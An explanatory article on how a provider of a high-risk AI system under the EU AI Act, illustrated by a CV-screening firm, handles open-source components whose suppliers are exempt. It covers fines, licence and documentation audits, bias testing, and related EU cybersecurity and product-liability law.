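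For a small firm with a turnover of €40 million, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €1.2 million, because the lower figure applies and this is less than €15 million. The higher figure applies to a large company, so one with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to 3%, or €60 million. Actual fines should usually be much lower, because penalties must be proportionate and member states can provide for warnings.

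It is doubtful whether authorities can fine a company that supplies only a component, because the new provision names only "providers and operators". The publisher of a software library is not an operator under Article 3(8), which defines the term as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. The Austrian regulator RTR lists the same six. The opening words of Article 99(4), which activeMind.legal reproduces, likewise refer to provisions "related to operators or notified bodies", and the publisher is not a notified body either.

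The word "operators" is not a clear enough legal basis for fining suppliers, because it is ambiguous and reading it to include them would contradict the Act's own definition. The argument for including them is that providers are already operators, so the extra word should add someone, and the supplier is the only other party with a duty under paragraph 4. But the same provision also covers paragraph 2, under which the original provider no longer counts as the provider of the changed system, and the drafters may have added "operators" to cover that company.

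The definition of a provider covers developers of AI systems and general-purpose models, but not developers of narrow models. The publisher of the handwriting model would therefore probably not be fined even if a court held that it was not exempt. Businesses that publish complete AI systems or general-purpose models are at greater risk of a fine because they count as providers. The company that sells the high-risk system also counts as a provider. An authority could fine that company for a missing agreement even if it could not fine the supplier that refused to sign, so the company has a strong reason to check a supplier's claim to be exempt.

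## How a provider complies when a supplier is exempt

A provider that builds on an exempt component must meet the same requirements as a provider that has a signed contract with its supplier, but it has to find the information it needs on its own. It must also report and investigate serious incidents, and Schnurr points out that the Act obliges suppliers to help with this only to the extent that Article 25(4) covers it. An exempt supplier can decline, so the provider may have to handle the incident alone.

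Five of the provider's obligations depend most on facts about components. The facts in the table come from Schnurr's proposals and the European Commission's *Annex IV*, the Act's list of what technical documentation must contain.

| Obligation | Facts the provider needs | Can it find them without the supplier? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | The component's purpose, risks the supplier found, what it did about them | Mostly, through its own risk analysis |
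| Data governance (Article 10) | Origin, content and quality of training data, known gaps, bias checks | Only if someone has published them |
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Outside tools and systems, versions, data sheets, test reports | Partly |
| Accuracy and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Error rates, conditions that make performance worse, vulnerabilities | Mostly, through tests |
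| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Updates, newly found flaws, changes of purpose | Partly, by watching public releases |

### Step 1: list the components

Suppose a small firm sells software that reads CVs and ranks applicants, which is a high-risk use. The software runs on an open-source machine-learning library. Before each release, the firm checks the rankings with an open-source fairness-testing toolkit. A small open model picks out the skills in each CV. A large language model under the Apache 2.0 licence summarises the CV for the recruiter, and a hosting company runs that model for a monthly fee.

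The toolkit belongs on the list because Annex IV covers third-party tools, but it is easy to forget since it never reaches customers. The list should also include anything each part was built on, such as the older model that someone adapted into the skills model.

| Part | Written agreement required? | Missing evidence | How the firm can produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning library | No | Security flaws, effects of updates | Vulnerability databases, repeat tests after each update |
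| Fairness-testing toolkit | No | Whether it calculates its measures correctly | Run it on invented data with a known bias |
| Skills model | Very probably not | Accuracy on the firm's CVs, training data | Test on labelled CVs; it cannot reconstruct the training data |
| Large language model | Yes, read literally | Errors in CV summaries, details of training data | Test the summaries, read the public training summary, ask the developer |
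| Hosting service | Yes | Logs, version changes, security measures | Obtain them under the agreement |

The language model is the difficult case because its developer is not exempt but has no contract with the firm. As the previous section explained, it is doubtful that the duty applies here. The firm should accept any standard terms the developer offers. If there are none, it should ask for an agreement and keep a record of the request. An unanswered request does not satisfy a legal duty, but it should count in the firm's favour if an authority considers a fine.

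The hosting contract can help the firm get information from the developer. Under Schnurr's approach, the hosting company would collect the information and pass it on. This works if the hosting company and the developer have a commercial relationship, but a hosting company that only downloaded the weights is in no better position than the firm to get it.

The contract should in any case require the hosting company to give notice before it changes the model version and to give the firm access to logs. Providers must keep any logs that are under their control, but Schnurr notes that they typically cannot access logs generated inside a service they reach over the internet.

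### Step 2: confirm each licence and version

The firm should find the licence in the original repository, save a copy, and note the exact version it downloaded. This takes minutes for the library. Models need more care, as two large audits of Hugging Face and the code-sharing platform GitHub have shown.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined datasets, models and applications labelled with one of three common permissive licences. Of 4,077 such models, 95.8% lacked the licence text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Among the applications on GitHub, 74.2% had both. Only 5.75% of the applications that used a model with a complete notice kept that notice.

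The researchers warn that a licence may not cover reuse if the licence text is missing. That seems too strict when a model's owner posts it with a clear Apache 2.0 label, since the label shows which terms the owner offers. The label is weaker evidence of those terms when somebody else has posted a copy or adaptation of the model.

Licence labels also change between dataset and application. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application, and found that 62.3% included at least one item with no declared licence. Among chains in which every item declared a licence, permissive licences remained in place from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, while share-alike licences, which require adaptations to keep the same terms, did so in only 4.7%.

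These figures cover labels. A changed label is not always a breach, because lawyers disagree about whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it. The sample is also limited to popular items and to models that declare their training data, which only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face do.

One of their examples, the small language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, closely resembles the firm's skills model. It has an Apache 2.0 label, and 1,656 applications on GitHub use it. Of its 21 declared training datasets, nine have no declared licence and three have share-alike terms.

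A wrong licence label could also mean that the exemption does not apply. If the skills model was adapted from a model whose licence forbids commercial use, its publisher cannot make it open-source by relabelling it. The publisher would then not be exempt, and the firm would have no right to sell a product containing the model.

### Step 3: collect the published documentation

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) measures how much documentation a provider can expect to find. The study used an automated tool to compile public information about 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads, into a standard inventory. The inventory contained a licence for 73% of the models, training datasets for 39%, technical limitations for 17% and a safety-risk assessment for 10%.

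The tool probably missed some information. It found evaluation metrics for none of the models, whereas *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), an analysis of 100 model cards, found them in more than 90%. The true figures for limitations and safety risks may also be higher. But even after a generous correction, many widely used models would still lack a usable account of their weaknesses.

Some of the information exists but is hard to find. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish language models and 95 who reuse them. The two groups differed significantly on where 16 of 20 kinds of information belong. The firm should therefore check research papers, linked code repositories and discussion pages as well as the model card. It can also write to the maintainer. An exempt supplier doesn't have to reply, but a short, specific question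 may well get an answer.

### Step 4: test what the documentation does not show

Even a well-documented model needs testing. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), a study of 500 models, found only a weak correlation between how complete a model card was and how well the model performed. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, 42% of respondents who reuse models said that one of their main concerns was models performing worse than their published claims.

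Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* page lists what a provider should be able to show, including documented error rates and reports of robustness tests under difficult conditions. The firm can produce both for the skills model by labelling a sample of CVs by hand and comparing the model's output with those labels.

The sample has to be large enough to tell a real difference from chance. Suppose the firm labels 500 CVs from women and 500 from men, and the model finds every skill in 86% of the women's CVs and 90% of the men's. The difference is 4 percentage points, but the margin of error (at 95% confidence) is also about 4 points, so the difference could be chance. With 2,000 CVs from each group, the margin falls to about 2 points, and the same difference would be hard to dismiss as chance. At five minutes per CV, labelling all 4,000 takes more than 330 hours.

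Tests for ethnic bias need data that EU privacy law specially protects. The Act allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. According to a recital of the 2026 amendment, providers can already rely on this permission while they prepare for the high-risk rules.

Security is harder to test. Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers, where appropriate, to guard against attackers who tamper with pre-trained components. A provider can scan the downloaded files for malicious code and try unusual inputs, but no practical test can rule out a hidden trigger in a model's weights.

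### What tests cannot replace

Suppose the publisher of the skills model says only that it trained the model on "CVs and job advertisements". The data governance rule, reproduced on RGPD's *Article 10* page, covers how developers collected the data, where it came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. Annex IV requires much the same information "where relevant". The firm cannot find out by testing the model whether the people whose CVs were used knew about this use, which countries they lived in, or who decided what counted as a skill.

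The gap also makes the test results harder to interpret. If the model often misses skills from care work, the firm cannot tell whether the training data included few carers or whether the people who labelled it did not regard care as skilled. Any public collection of CVs may also have been in the training data, which would make the model's test score too high, so the firm should test the model on CVs that have never been online.

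It is unclear whether Article 10 applies to training that someone else did before the firm downloaded the model. When a system is developed without training techniques, the article's rules apply only to testing data, and the firm could argue that it trained nothing. But the main rule concerns systems that use such techniques, whoever applied them, and Schnurr assumes that suppliers' training data matters. His reading fits the purpose of the rule better, since otherwise a provider could avoid most of Article 10 by downloading a finished model. The firm should not rely on the narrower reading for a component that affects who gets an interview.

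### Steps 5 and 6: record the gaps, then keep, replace or buy support

For each missing fact, the firm should record in its risk management file where it looked, whom it asked, which test covers part of the gap and what risk remains. The firm would need this record to explain to an authority why it kept the component, though the record does not excuse a breach.

**Keeping the component** requires no licence fee, but the firm must watch for updates and security warnings, repeat its tests when something changes, and take over maintenance of the code if the project is abandoned. This is a good choice for the library and the toolkit, because anyone can inspect their code.

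**Replacing it** means buying a commercial product or building a substitute, then testing the whole system again. After launch, a replacement may count as a substantial modification, which requires a new conformity assessment. For the skills model, replacement is probably worth the extra work and expense. The firm could choose a model with documented data or train its own on CVs it has the right to use. Training the existing model further would not help, because the unknown data would still influence it.

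**Buying support** gives the firm someone to answer questions and fix faults, but a support team cannot supply information that nobody recorded. Support is most useful for software that the firm cannot maintain alone.

Whether paid support affects the exemption depends on who sells it. If an unrelated company does, the maintainer's status does not change, but that company is supplying its own service and needs a written agreement with the firm. If the maintainer sells it, the component may count as monetised under recital 103, and the support is a paid service outside the exemption. In both cases, the firm should include the terms Article 25(4) requires in the support contract, which also removes any doubt about the component.

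### What the studies mean for recital 89

Recital 89 relies on encouragement, which is reasonable for conventional software, where most projects at least state their licence properly. The studies suggest that encouragement is not enough for models. Researchers proposed model cards in 2019 and Hugging Face supports them, but basic facts are still often missing.

Only 22% of the publishers surveyed by Ajibode and colleagues said they fully document more than 80% of their models. The true share may be lower, since only 50 of the 697 publishers invited took part, and those who care about documentation were probably more likely to answer. Nearly two thirds said time pressure always or often prevents complete documentation, while about 13% said the same of competitive concerns.

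Maintainers' lack of time is easier for policymakers to fix than secrecy. Tools that fill in model cards automatically, or funding for maintainers to write them, would probably achieve more than another appeal to good practice. Providers may also press maintainers to document their models once the high-risk rules apply, if they start to reject undocumented ones.

### Two other EU laws on open-source components

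The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/2847) sets security requirements for software and connected devices. It probably applies to the firm if customers install its product, but generally not if the firm offers only a website. Manufacturers must exercise due diligence when they integrate other people's components, including non-commercial open-source ones. They must report any vulnerability they find in a component to its maintainer and share any fix they write. They must also keep a machine-readable list of at least the main components, so the firm could use its list from step 1 to comply with both laws.

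The Cyber Resilience Act also has a category for "open-source software stewards", such as foundations that give lasting support to open-source projects intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a documented security policy, cooperate with authorities and report certain vulnerabilities and incidents, but authorities cannot fine them. This design is better than the AI Act's exemption because it sets out what manufacturers must do about free components and places light duties on organisations with the resources to meet them, without burdening volunteers. Under the AI Act, providers have to work out the equivalent steps themselves.

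A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can also count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, provided its declaration of conformity shows the required level of protection. The Cyber Resilience Act's main obligations apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for recruitment systems. The European Commission's July 2026 notice, *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, announces guidance that includes 67 practical examples and also covers open-source software.

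The new Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) covers compensation for people harmed by defective products, including software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It does not apply to open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. But if a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product and a defect in it causes harm, the manufacturer is liable, not the volunteer who supplied the software. The AI Act divides responsibility similarly, but under the directive the injured person can claim compensation.

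The directive will rarely matter to the CV-screening firm. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data, so a rejected applicant who suffers discrimination or loses income must rely on other laws. It matters much more to a company that builds an open-source component into a surgical robot. A court can order that company to disclose evidence and must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to do so. The company could therefore lose the case because it kept poor records about the component.
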